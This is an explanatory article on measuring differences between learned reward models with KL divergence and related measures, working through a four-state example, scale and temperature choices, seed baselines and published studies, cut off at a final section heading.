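# Comparing learned reward models with KL divergence, and what the comparison says about policies

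## Reward models, policies and KL divergence

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a number to a state, a transition or a response. Engineers train one when they can't write a formula for what they want a system to do, such as answer questions helpfully. They then train a policy to get high scores from the reward model. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that the system uses to choose its actions or responses. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the first ChatGPT.

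Two reward models built for the same job seldom give the same numbers. One candidate measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951 and which RLHF practitioners already use to keep a policy close to its starting point. But KL divergence compares probability distributions, and a reward model is not a probability distribution. The phrase "KL divergence between two reward models" therefore has no single agreed definition, and a number reported under that name means little unless the reader knows which distributions were compared.

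### A thermostat and a chatbot

Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains states, actions, transitions, rewards and policies using a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. A transition is the step from one state to the next. The room warms with the heater on and cools with it off, at a speed that depends on physics, not on the thermostat. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A sensible policy is "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise".

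A policy's success depends on its return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Usually the sum is discounted: each reward counts for a little less the later it comes, by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. Suppose the room reads 65°F, then 69°F, then 71°F, so that the rewards are 0, 1 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is

$$0 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 1 = 1.71.$$

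A thermostat that reached the right band one step later would receive rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.81. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The definition uses the expected return because transitions may be partly random.

Policies are optimised for return rather than for the reward at any one step, so two reward functions can disagree at almost every step and still favour the same actions. The standard example is potential shaping, which adds to each step's reward a suitable term that depends only on the states before and after the step.

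Language models are a simpler case in most respects. The prompt serves as the state and the whole response as the action. The usual set-up has no transitions, because the response to one prompt does not affect which prompt comes next. The reward model gives the finished response one score, and there are no later rewards to discount, so the return equals the reward. Long conversations and tool-using agents do have transitions, but much of the published work on language-model reward models concerns a single prompt and response.

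### Learning a reward from pairs of responses

The thermostat's reward took one line to write. Nobody can define in one line which of two answers is better, but people can judge case by case. So developers show annotators a prompt $x$ with two responses, record which one each annotator picks, and fit a function to the choices. The function is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top that outputs one number.

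To get from choices to numbers they need an assumption about how the two relate, and nearly everyone starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

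If the scores are 2 and 1, the first response wins with probability $\sigma(2 - 1) \approx 0.73$. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices probable, by minimising $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the dataset. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked the response with score 2 and 1.31 if they picked the other. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same formula works for robots and game-playing agents, with the summed reward of a stretch of behaviour in place of $r(x,y)$. People do not follow the formula exactly, and the survey lists several replacements for it.

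The formula contains only a difference of scores. Change 2 and 1 to 102 and 101 and the gap is still 1, the probability is still 0.73 and the loss is still the same. In general, take any reward model $r$ and add a constant $C(x)$ that may vary from prompt to prompt:

$$\big(r(x,y_1) + C(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + C(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

The constant $C(x)$ cancels, so preference data cannot determine it, however much is collected. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the learned reward converges to the true one up to an additive constant.

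A reward model trained on pairs of responses therefore has an arbitrary zero point for each prompt. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another is no evidence that the response with the 5 is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that one should judge such a model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, rather than by its raw scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or the lowest of their scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own zero. They therefore added a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is consistent with its source, don't have an arbitrary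 zero and don't need this penalty.

Doubling both scores, however, from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2, raises the predicted preference from 0.73 to $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. If annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the data therefore determine the size of the gaps between scores. But a policy that always returns the highest-scoring response behaves the same before and after the doubling. Two reward models can thus make different predictions about annotators and lead to the same behaviour, so a measure that detects the difference in predictions may not reflect any difference in behaviour.

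### KL divergence

For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, the KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each outcome is under $P$ than under $Q$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

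A fair coin and a biased one are enough to show how it behaves; Nobel (2023), in *Total Variation Distance and Kullback-Liebler Divergence*, a set of lecture slides, works through the same pair in general form. Let $P$ give heads and tails 0.5 each, and let $Q$ give heads 0.1 and tails 0.9. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} = 0.805 - 0.294 = 0.511 \text{ nats},$$

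$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} = -0.161 + 0.529 = 0.368 \text{ nats}.$$

The two directions give different values because they weight the outcomes differently. The ratio between the two coins' probabilities is most extreme for heads. Heads dominates the sum under $P$, where it comes up half the time, but hardly counts under $Q$, where it comes up once in ten tosses. Because of this asymmetry, statisticians call KL a "divergence" rather than a "distance", and anyone who reports a KL figure has to say which distribution came first.

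If the biased coin $Q$ never lands heads while $P$ still gives heads a probability of 0.5, the ratio $0.5/0$ has no finite value and $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is infinite. The reverse divergence is finite. Outcomes with zero probability under $Q$ contribute nothing by convention, and $Q$ puts all its probability on tails, so $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Exact zeros are rare in neural networks, but near-zeros have a similar effect. If $Q$ gives heads a probability of 0.001, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is still about 0.69 nats, but $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is 2.76 nats, because a single outcome that $Q$ makes very unlikely can supply most of the total.

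Single terms of the sum can be negative, as both calculations show, but the total never is, and it equals zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. The proof takes a line. Since $\ln t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} \le \sum_x \big(Q(x) - P(x)\big) \le 1 - 1 = 0,$$

where the sums run over the outcomes that $P$ allows. The last step works only because probabilities are non-negative and add up to one. *Designing losses for data-free training of normalizing flows on Boltzmann distributions* (2023) attaches exactly this warning to the formula: drop either condition and the guarantee goes with it.

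Reward scores need not be nonnegative or sum to one, as the probabilities in a KL divergence must. Suppose one reward model gives two responses the scores 1 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula these are the same model, because their scores differ only by a constant. Yet applying the KL formula to the raw scores gives $\ln\tfrac12 + \ln\tfrac12 = -1.39$, when the divergence between identical models should be zero. Reward models also commonly give negative scores, for which the logarithm may be undefined.

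Reward models must be represented as probability distributions before the KL divergence between them can be computed. One method exponentiates the scores and divides by the total, which gives a softmax distribution. Another counts how often each score occurs, and a third uses the response probabilities of the policies that the two models produce. These methods give different KL quantities, which need not rise and fall together.

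### Why compare reward models at all

The rollout method evaluates a reward model by training a policy on it and observing what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), who use this term in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, identify two ways in which the method misleads. It gives false negatives when the reward is fine but the training algorithm fails to optimise it, a problem that *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also raises. It gives false positives when the policy behaves well in the test environment although the reward is wrong.

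Comparing reward functions by training policies on them is also slow. In slides for their paper, Gleave and colleagues report timings for a simple control task: training policies took just over four hours for three random seeds, while comparing the reward functions directly took 17 seconds. The 17-second comparison gave a fairly coarse estimate, and a finer one, with eight times as many samples and thirty seeds, took almost two hours. The direct comparison still saves a lot of time, but it is useful only if its result predicts how the policies would behave.

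Researchers compare rewards directly partly to make predictions with little compute, and partly to check a learned reward against a known one. Benchmark designers have the true reward function, or can train a substitute on a much larger set of human judgements, so the comparison measures how well the learning method worked. Repeating it at successive checkpoints shows how the reward model changes during training. In a maze task, Gleave and colleagues found that the distance between each checkpoint and the true reward correlated closely with the return lost by policies trained on that checkpoint.

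Outside benchmarks there is usually no true reward to compare against, so people compare learned reward models with each other to see whether a second training run would have given the same answer. Often it would not. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task that differed only in their random seeds (five pretraining runs, each fine-tuned five times). On a summarisation task, the largest of these models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidate summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Near-ties between summaries could explain some of these disagreements but not all, because models from other pretraining runs also scored the winning summaries significantly lower than the model that had picked them.

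*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found disagreement even among ten reward models that shared one frozen language model and differed only in their small scoring layers. The variance of their scores for the same response averaged above 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about two points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-point gap between two responses means the higher-scoring one is preferred with 88% probability, compared with 50% when the scores are equal. The paper's further analysis shows that differences in the models' arbitrary zero points explain at most part of this spread.

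Gleave and colleagues also suggest sorting many reward models into clusters. They argue that a large cluster is more likely to be right because several methods arrived at a similar result. That argument is weaker when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found errors that every model in a group shared, so agreement within a group doesn't rule out such errors.

The case for looking past behaviour is easiest to see in a shop. In the first version of their paper Gleave and colleagues imagine a robot that buys fruit for someone who likes apricots, tolerates plums and abhors durians. Call the fruits A, B and C, so that the true order is A over B over C. The robot has learned the order A, C, B. Some invented scores make the consequences plain:

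| | Apricots (A) | Plums (B) | Durians (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's reward | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Learned reward | 3 | −3 | 0 |

While the shop has apricots, both rewards lead to the same purchase and the user gets 3 every time. A tester who watched the robot for a year would find nothing wrong. When apricots run out, the user's own reward would favour plums, but the robot buys durians, which the user hates, and the user gets −3 instead of 0. Pairwise accuracy might not have revealed the error either. The learned order is correct for A against B and for A against C, so if nearly all the test pairs include an apricot, the reward model scores close to 100%.

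The published version of the paper replaces the fruit with three abstract states and makes the more general point that the trouble starts whenever the starting conditions or the transitions change. A missing option is only one such change. The same paper describes two reward functions on a small grid that have the same best route as long as every move succeeds. One of them has a steep penalty next to the route. Once the agent sometimes slips sideways, the best policy for that reward function is to walk further from the penalty, at a small loss of reward on each trip, and the best policies for the two reward functions are no longer the same.

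Comparing the scores directly would have revealed the swapped fruit before the shortage if the comparison had included plums and durians.

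## Computing a KL divergence between two reward models

Four states are enough to show how much a KL figure depends on the way scores become probabilities. Call the states a, b, c and d, suppose that they occur equally often, and let a reward model score them 0, 1, 2 and 3. Now compare that model with five altered copies of itself:

- reversed: (3, 2, 1, 0)
- multiplied by five: (0, 5, 10, 15)
- top two swapped: (0, 1, 3, 2)
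- bottom two swapped: (1, 0, 2, 3)
- ten added: (10, 11, 12, 13)

A policy that heads for the highest-scoring state goes to d under the original scores, and still does after the multiplication, the addition and the swap at the bottom. It goes to c after the swap at the top and to a after the reversal. A measure useful for predicting behaviour would therefore assign larger values to the reversal and the top swap than to the other three changes. None of the three KL divergences below does that on the raw scores.

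### Score distributions

Score-distribution KL compares how often each model gives each score. To compute it, you score the same sample of states with both models, tally each model's scores, and apply the KL formula to the two sets of frequencies.

The original model and the reversed copy both give each of the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 a quarter of the time. Every ratio in the formula is therefore 1, every logarithm is 0, and the KL is 0, although the two models rank every pair of states in opposite orders. Both swaps also give 0, for the same reason. Adding ten gives an infinite KL, because the original scores never occur in the altered copy. Multiplying by five does too, because the scores 1, 2 and 3 never occur in that copy.

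The counts preserve the zero point, spread and shape of the scores, but not which state received which score. This is close to the opposite of what one wants when comparing two models. The counts are more defensible for monitoring one model over time, for example to notice that scores on this month's prompts are lower than last month's.

### Softmax distributions over shared states

Softmax KL keeps the link. Take a fixed list of states, exponentiate each model's scores and divide by the total:

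$$P_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)/\tau}}{\sum_{s'} e^{r(s')/\tau}}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature, which for now is 1. If one state occurs twice as often as another, list it twice.

Exponentiating 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, which add up to 31.19. The four probabilities are therefore 0.032, 0.087, 0.237 and 0.644. Writing $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ for the two models' totals, the KL divergence at temperature 1 simplifies to

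$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, P_2) = \sum_s P_1(s)\,\big(r_1(s) - r_2(s)\big) + \ln \frac{Z_2}{Z_1}.$$

The reversed copy has the same total as the original, so the last term vanishes and

$$0.032 \times (-3) + 0.087 \times (-1) + 0.237 \times 1 + 0.644 \times 3 = 1.99 \text{ nats}.$$

Adding 10 to every score lowers the sum by 10 and raises the last term by 10, so the KL is 0. Softmax KL ignores a constant added to every score but keeps everything else, including the scale. Keeping the scale is a problem because multiplying every score by 5 gives 1.60 nats, nearly as much as a complete reversal, without changing the ranking. Swapping the top two states gives only 0.41 nats, even though it changes which state is best.

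### Predicted preferences

Preference KL compares the two models' predictions of which response annotators will prefer. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, each model's Bradley–Terry probability defines a Bernoulli distribution. Preference KL is the KL divergence between these two distributions, averaged over the pairs.

The example has six pairs: three with a gap of 1, two with a gap of 2 and one with a gap of 3. Where the gap is 1, the original model gives the higher state a 0.73 chance of winning and the reversed copy gives it 0.27, so that

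$$0.73 \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} + 0.27 \ln\frac{0.27}{0.73} = 0.46 \text{ nats}.$$

The same calculation gives 1.52 nats for a gap of 2 and 2.72 nats for a gap of 3. The average over the six pairs is 1.19 nats. The table lists all the results, each with the original model first.

| Change to the scores | Best state | Score-distribution KL | Softmax KL | Preference KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | changes | 0 | 1.99 | 1.19 |
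| Multiplied by five | same | infinite | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| Top two swapped | changes | 0 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Bottom two swapped | same | 0 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Ten added | same | infinite | 0 | 0 |

A softmax over two states is the Bradley–Terry formula, so preference KL is softmax KL taken two states at a time. Softmax KL weights each state by its probability under the first model, so high-scoring states dominate, and a swap at the top counts about seven times as much as a swap at the bottom. Preference KL weights every pair equally, so both swaps give 0.11. The softmax weighting is more relevant to a policy that will only produce high-scoring responses, while the equal weighting is better for checking how well a model predicts annotators.

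Preference KL also has the closest link to how reward models are trained. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that minimising the usual training loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the annotators' recorded choices and the model's predicted win probabilities. Preference KL between two models replaces the human choices with one model's predictions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* uses preference KL in its convergence proof, with the true preference probabilities as the first argument. It caps the log ratio at a fixed value because the uncapped KL can diverge. The cap is also useful in practice, because without it a single pair contributes 49 nats if the first model scores the two responses equally and the second separates them by 100 points.

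Two other quantities are often given the same name. The first, KL between induced policies, compares the probabilities of responses under the policies produced by optimising each reward model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds it for policies that draw several candidates and favour the high-scoring ones, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes that computing it exactly for two arbitrary language models is hard. The second, KL between visited states, compares the distributions of states that two policies visit and doesn't use reward scores.

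### Fixing the states and the scale

The procedure starts with a list of states, which must be the same for both models and for every later comparison. For language models, the list is a set of prompts with several responses each. The responses should not all come from one language model. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that reward models rank the outputs of their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do, even when the training data is the same. If all the responses came from the base model of one of the two reward models, this tendency would bias the comparison.

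Published reward models differ in scale far more than the factor of five in the example. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The mean score ranged from −30.4 to 16.6 and the variance from under 0.001 to 12.0. Even two versions of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model had variances of 12.0 and 1.0. At temperature 1, the softmax of a model with a variance below 0.001 is almost flat, so reversing its ranking would produce a softmax KL of about 0.002 nats at most, which a reader would mistake for no change.

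The usual remedy is to standardise each model's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In the example, softmax KL is then 0 for both the multiplied and the shifted copies, and it falls to 1.65 for the reversal and 0.32 for the top swap. Because rescaling no longer produces a spurious divergence, softmax KL now ranks the changes as a user who cares about the best state would.

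With more than one prompt, the mean has to be subtracted separately for each prompt, because preference training leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Suppose that a and b are two responses to one prompt, and c and d are two responses to another. Adding 2 to both scores on the first prompt gives (2, 3, 2, 3), which leaves the predictions about annotators unchanged. But a single softmax over all four states gives a KL of 0.33 nats between the original and shifted scores, not far below the 0.41 for a real change of the best state. The safest method is to compute one softmax per prompt and average the KL over prompts, which removes the constants automatically. Dividing by a separate standard deviation for each prompt would greatly inflate score differences on prompts where all the responses are nearly tied, so it is better to use one standard deviation for the whole list, calculated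 after subtracting the prompt means.

Standardising removes differences in how strongly two models prefer one state to another. The copy with scores five times as large gives the higher of two adjacent states a 99.3% chance of winning, against 73% for the original, but after standardising the two models agree. This loss is acceptable for softmax KL, which is used to compare which states score highest. For preference KL between two models trained on pairs, the raw scores are the right input.

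Christian and colleagues avoided the problem of scale by comparing rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the example, tau is 1 for the multiplied and shifted copies, −1 for the reversal and 0.67 for either swap. It is easy to report next to a KL figure, but it counts a near-tie as heavily as a large gap, and a swap at the bottom of the ranking as heavily as one at the top.

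### Setting the temperature

Once the scores have a common scale, the temperature determines how much of the probability goes to the highest ones, so a softmax KL can't be interpreted unless its temperature is stated. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.2 is the same as multiplying them by five. As the temperature rises, both softmax distributions flatten and the KL approaches 0, however much the scores differ. As it falls, nearly all the probability in each distribution goes to that model's highest-scoring state, so the KL approaches 0 if the two models have the same top state and grows without limit if they don't. On the raw scores, the KL for the top swap is 0.003 nats at temperature 10, 0.41 at temperature 1 and about 10 at temperature 0.1.

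Low temperatures also reduce the effective sample size. If standardised scores roughly follow a bell curve, 1,000 states are equivalent to about 370 equally probable ones at temperature 1, but only about 18 at temperature 0.5, where the estimate depends on a handful of top-scoring states. No temperature is correct in general, so it seems best to report the divergence at three or four, for instance 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations, and to be suspicious of any conclusion that holds at only one of them.

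### Bins, zeros and density estimates

Comparing score distributions requires binning the scores, because real reward models give decimal scores that almost never repeat exactly. Softmax KL and preference KL need no bins, since their outcomes are states and pairs, respectively.

The KL can depend heavily on how the score distributions are estimated. For the copy with ten added to every score, it is infinite with bins one point wide, 0 with a single bin from 0 to 20, and 40 nats with a normal distribution fitted to each set of scores. Normal distributions may also fit real scores poorly, because all ten models that Christian and colleagues tested had score distributions with a longer tail on the high side.

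A common fix for empty bins is to add a tiny constant to every probability and rescale. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) does this with a constant of $10^{-10}$ when rounding errors leave a distribution with all its weight on one answer. This keeps the KL finite, but its value then depends almost entirely on the constant rather than on the two models. For the shifted copy, the KL is 21.6 nats with a constant of $10^{-10}$ and 12.4 nats with $10^{-6}$.

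### Direction and symmetric versions

KL divergence averages the log ratio of the two distributions over the first one, so their order matters. Multiplying the rewards by five gave 1.60 nats with the original model first. With the multiplied copy first, it gives 0.41, the same to two decimals as swapping the top two states. If one of the models serves as the reference, there is a case for putting the other one first. The sum then gives most weight to states that the model under test rates highly, and becomes large when the reference rates them poorly. A policy trained on the model would exploit that kind of error. It is safer to give the formula than to describe the direction in words, because the glossary in Lambert's textbook calls $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ the distance "from Q to P", while other authors write "from P to Q".

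When neither model is the reference, a symmetric measure avoids the choice. The most common is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12 (P + Q).$$

The average $M$ is positive wherever $P$ or $Q$ is, so no ratio has a zero denominator. The divergence never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, or 1 bit with base-2 logarithms. For the softmax distributions in the example, it is 0.38 for the reversal, 0.13 for the multiplication and 0.10 for the top swap. The divergence is symmetric but still sensitive to scale, so the multiplication gives a larger value than the swap unless the scores are first put on a common scale.

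*MaD-RL* (2026), which trains language models to match a target distribution, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence as an objective. It warns that although the divergence has an upper bound, the training signal derived from it does not. The method needs the same smoothing with this objective as with KL.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, so it also doesn't show how far apart two non-overlapping distributions are. Adding 10 to every score or adding 100 leaves no overlap with the original scores, and the divergence is $\ln 2$ in both cases. The Wasserstein distance distinguishes the two cases. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. For two equally long lists of scores, it is the average gap between corresponding entries after both lists are sorted. Adding 10 gives a distance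 of 10, adding 100 gives 100, and multiplying by five gives the average of 0, 4, 8 and 12, which is 6. The measure needs no bins and is always finite for finite lists. It only makes sense when the outcomes lie on a scale. Scores do, and so do survey answers from "very good" to "very bad", but unrelated responses do not. The distance between score distributions is still 0 for the reversal, because those distributions don't record which state received each score.

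### Error bars and a seed baseline

A KL estimate from a finite sample is too high on average when the true value is near zero. For two separate samples of 1,000 scores from the same distribution, sorted into 50 equally filled bins, the estimated KL averages about 0.05 nats instead of 0. This bias grows in proportion to the number of bins.

The simplest error bar comes from bootstrapping the prompts. Each bootstrap sample draws the original number of prompts with replacement, keeping each prompt's responses with it. Responses to the same prompt are correlated, so treating them as independent makes the error bar too narrow. The KL is recomputed, including the standardisation, on each of about a thousand samples. The middle 95% of the results shows how much the estimate depends on the particular prompts.

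A narrow error bar shows that the two models differ on this kind of prompt, but the difference may not be meaningful, because two runs of the same training recipe also differ. The baseline for comparison is the divergence between repeat runs, computed on the same states at the same temperature. Suppose a team changes its preference data and finds a softmax KL of 0.30 nats between the old reward model and the new one. If two seeds of the old recipe differ by only 0.02 nats, the new data had an effect beyond seed variation, but if they differ by 0.25 nats, the result is little evidence of one. Five repeat runs give ten pairs, which is enough for a rough estimate of the spread.

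A baseline from repeat runs depends on how much of the training is repeated. Retraining only the scoring layer, as in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, takes little compute but misses any variation in the rest of the network. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes a fuller version, in which each run starts from the same pretrained model with a newly randomised final layer and fine-tunes the entire network. Every data point gets a random weight of either 0 or 2, so each run trains on a different half of the data. Even that version holds the pretraining fixed, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models rank responses more similarly when they share a pretraining run than when they don't. A baseline that varies only the fine-tuning seed will therefore be too low for judging two models with separate pretraining.

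Changing the base model is a larger change still. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. As answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and freedom relatively higher, while the Gemma-based models favored words about love and friendship. The difference persisted when the preference data and training process were identical. Measuring the effect of a new dataset therefore requires using the same base for the old and new reward models, and for the models trained with different seeds as a baseline. Otherwise the KL mixes the effect of the data with that of the base.

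### Finding the states behind the number

KL divergence is a sum over states, so listing its terms shows where two models disagree, which the total alone does not. The table lists these terms for the two changes that affect the best state, using the softmax distributions at temperature 1.

| State | Top swap, KL term | Top swap, JS term | Reversal, KL term | Reversal, JS term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
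| a | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.17 |
| b | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| c | −0.24 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| d | 0.64 | 0.05 | 1.93 | 0.17 |
| Total | 0.41 | 0.10 | 1.99 | 0.38 |

The KL terms for individual states are hard to interpret. In the top swap, state c has a negative term, which suggests that it makes the models more alike, even though its rise is half of the change. In the reversal, state d supplies 97% of the total, while the equally large change at state a appears as a small negative term. The terms of the Jensen–Shannon divergence are never negative, and here they divide the change evenly between the states that traded places, so they are better for a list that people will read. For preference KL, the list contains pairs of states instead. In the top swap, the pair c and d accounts for 68% of the total.

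*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same additive property to find which sentence of a source document a language model's answer depends on. The method deletes one sentence at a time, adds up the Jensen–Shannon divergences at every token of the answer, and picks the sentence with the highest sum. On three question-answering datasets, it found the right sentence about 10.7% more accurately on average than earlier methods.

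Long lists raise a further problem, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues ran into when they compared a Llama model with a Gemma model token by token. They treated the difference between the two models' log probabilities as an implicit reward. At first the extremes of the list were junk: tokens that neither model would ever produce, with probabilities so tiny that their logarithms differed enormously. The fix was to weight each difference by the average of the two probabilities,

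$$\tfrac12 (p + q)(\ln q - \ln p),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the token's probabilities under the Gemma and the Llama model. To test the formula, they fine-tuned a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority and checked which of several formulas recovered those words. This one did best. On the "greatest thing ever" question it put "Freedom" at the Llama end with 0.50 and "Love" near the Gemma end with −0.39. The most extreme entry of all, at −0.51, was the Markdown mark for bold type. The largest single difference between the two models on a question about values was thus one of formatting, which nobody would have guessed from the total.

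These weighted terms rank tokens, but they do not sum to a divergence. Their sum over the vocabulary is half the difference between the two directions of KL, which can be zero even when the two models are very different. Replacing the weight $\tfrac12(p+q)$ with $q - p$ makes every term nonnegative, and the terms then add up to the sum of the two directions of KL.

### Whose opinions reward models reward

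*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) is the most developed published example of this kind of measurement, and it compares reward models with people. Elle gave multiple-choice questions to seven open reward models that ranked high on the RewardBench leaderboard. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and a softmax turned the scores into a distribution of "opinions". The human distribution was the share of respondents who chose each answer.

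The human data came mainly from OpinionQA and PRISM. OpinionQA holds 493 questions from Pew Research surveys in the United States, with answers from 60 demographic groups. PRISM holds 27,172 conversations in which people from many countries rated language models' responses. Elle used the Wasserstein distance for OpinionQA because survey answers have an order. For PRISM, whose options have no order, Elle used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence and has a maximum of 1. "Alignment" is 1 minus the average distance, with distances divided by the largest possible distance, so 1 means a perfect match.

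On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for Beaver, a 7-billion-parameter model, to 0.930 for a Pythia-based model of about the same size. Alignment depended much more on the reward model than on the group of people it was compared with, but the order of the groups was fairly stable across models. On OpinionQA, the models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67, with high correlations for income (0.91) and political party (0.83) and almost none for citizenship (0.05). On PRISM, the correlations were weaker, between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the trait.

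The differences in overall alignment are hard to interpret because Elle applied the softmax to raw scores, so the scale of the scores affects the result. In the four-state example, multiplying the scores by five gives an alignment of 0.57 between the original and rescaled versions, lower than the 0.62 for swapping the top two states. Very small score gaps can instead raise a model's alignment. For example, if a population splits 40, 30, 20 and 10% over four answers, a reward model that gives all four the same score would reach an alignment of 0.80, well above Beaver's figure. Elle suggests that more capable models might align better overall, but differences in scale would also fit the data. Standardising the scores and recomputing the alignments could test that explanation.

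The ranking of groups is more reliable, since each model's scale stays the same while the groups vary. But the scale could still have affected the ranks, because a nearly flat distribution lies closest to whichever groups are most evenly divided.

Elle also applied the metric to pairs of reward models, but presents those results only as heatmaps, with little analysis and no seed baseline. Elle acknowledges that the study trained no policies on the reward models, used a single question format except in a check on one survey item (where the rankings held up), and gathered most of its data in the third quarter of 2024. Elle argues that rankings matter more than absolute scores because any two reward models with the same rankings would produce the same language model. This is true of a policy that always gives the top-ranked answer, but not in general of one that a KL penalty keeps near its starting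 point.

### Other published uses

Few others use Elle's approach. KL divergence is common in work on RLHF, but nearly always between policies. Researchers who compare reward models directly tend to use accuracy, rank correlations or the distances that Gleave and colleagues designed for the purpose.

In *Imperfect also Deserves Reward*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2021) used score distributions to check how well their reward models separated real actions from fake ones. The models were for systems that book trains and hotels by conversation, and the fake actions were made by replacing the right action with a random one from another domain. Score distributions suit this task because it involves one model and two groups of inputs. The researchers plotted histograms of the scores for each group and summarised the separation with a figure they called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Their figures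 run up to 3.73, but the standard Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, so they must have computed something else. A higher figure did not reliably mean a better reward. The model with 3.73 produced the best agent with one training algorithm (99.0% of conversations successful, against 98.1% for the model with 1.00) but a worse one with another (80.6% against 87.9%).

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, a theoretical paper by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), uses softmax KL to compare reward functions. An observer watches someone who is still learning what they like, such as a viewer trying out film genres, and guesses their reward function at every step. One of the paper's measures of the observer's error is the softmax KL over actions, with an explicit temperature and the guess as the first argument. The paper's reason for this order is that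 it penalises a guess that puts high probability on actions that are poor under the true reward. When there are many states, the measure compares the softmax distributions in each state and weights the results by how often the learner has visited that state.

The paper then assumes only that the learner's average shortfall against the best single action goes to zero over time. An observer can then do well at naming the best action by repeating the learner's last action. But the learner's choices don't reveal how much better that action is than the others, so for any method of guessing the full reward function, there is a learner on which the total KL keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps.

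## Removing differences that cannot change the best policy

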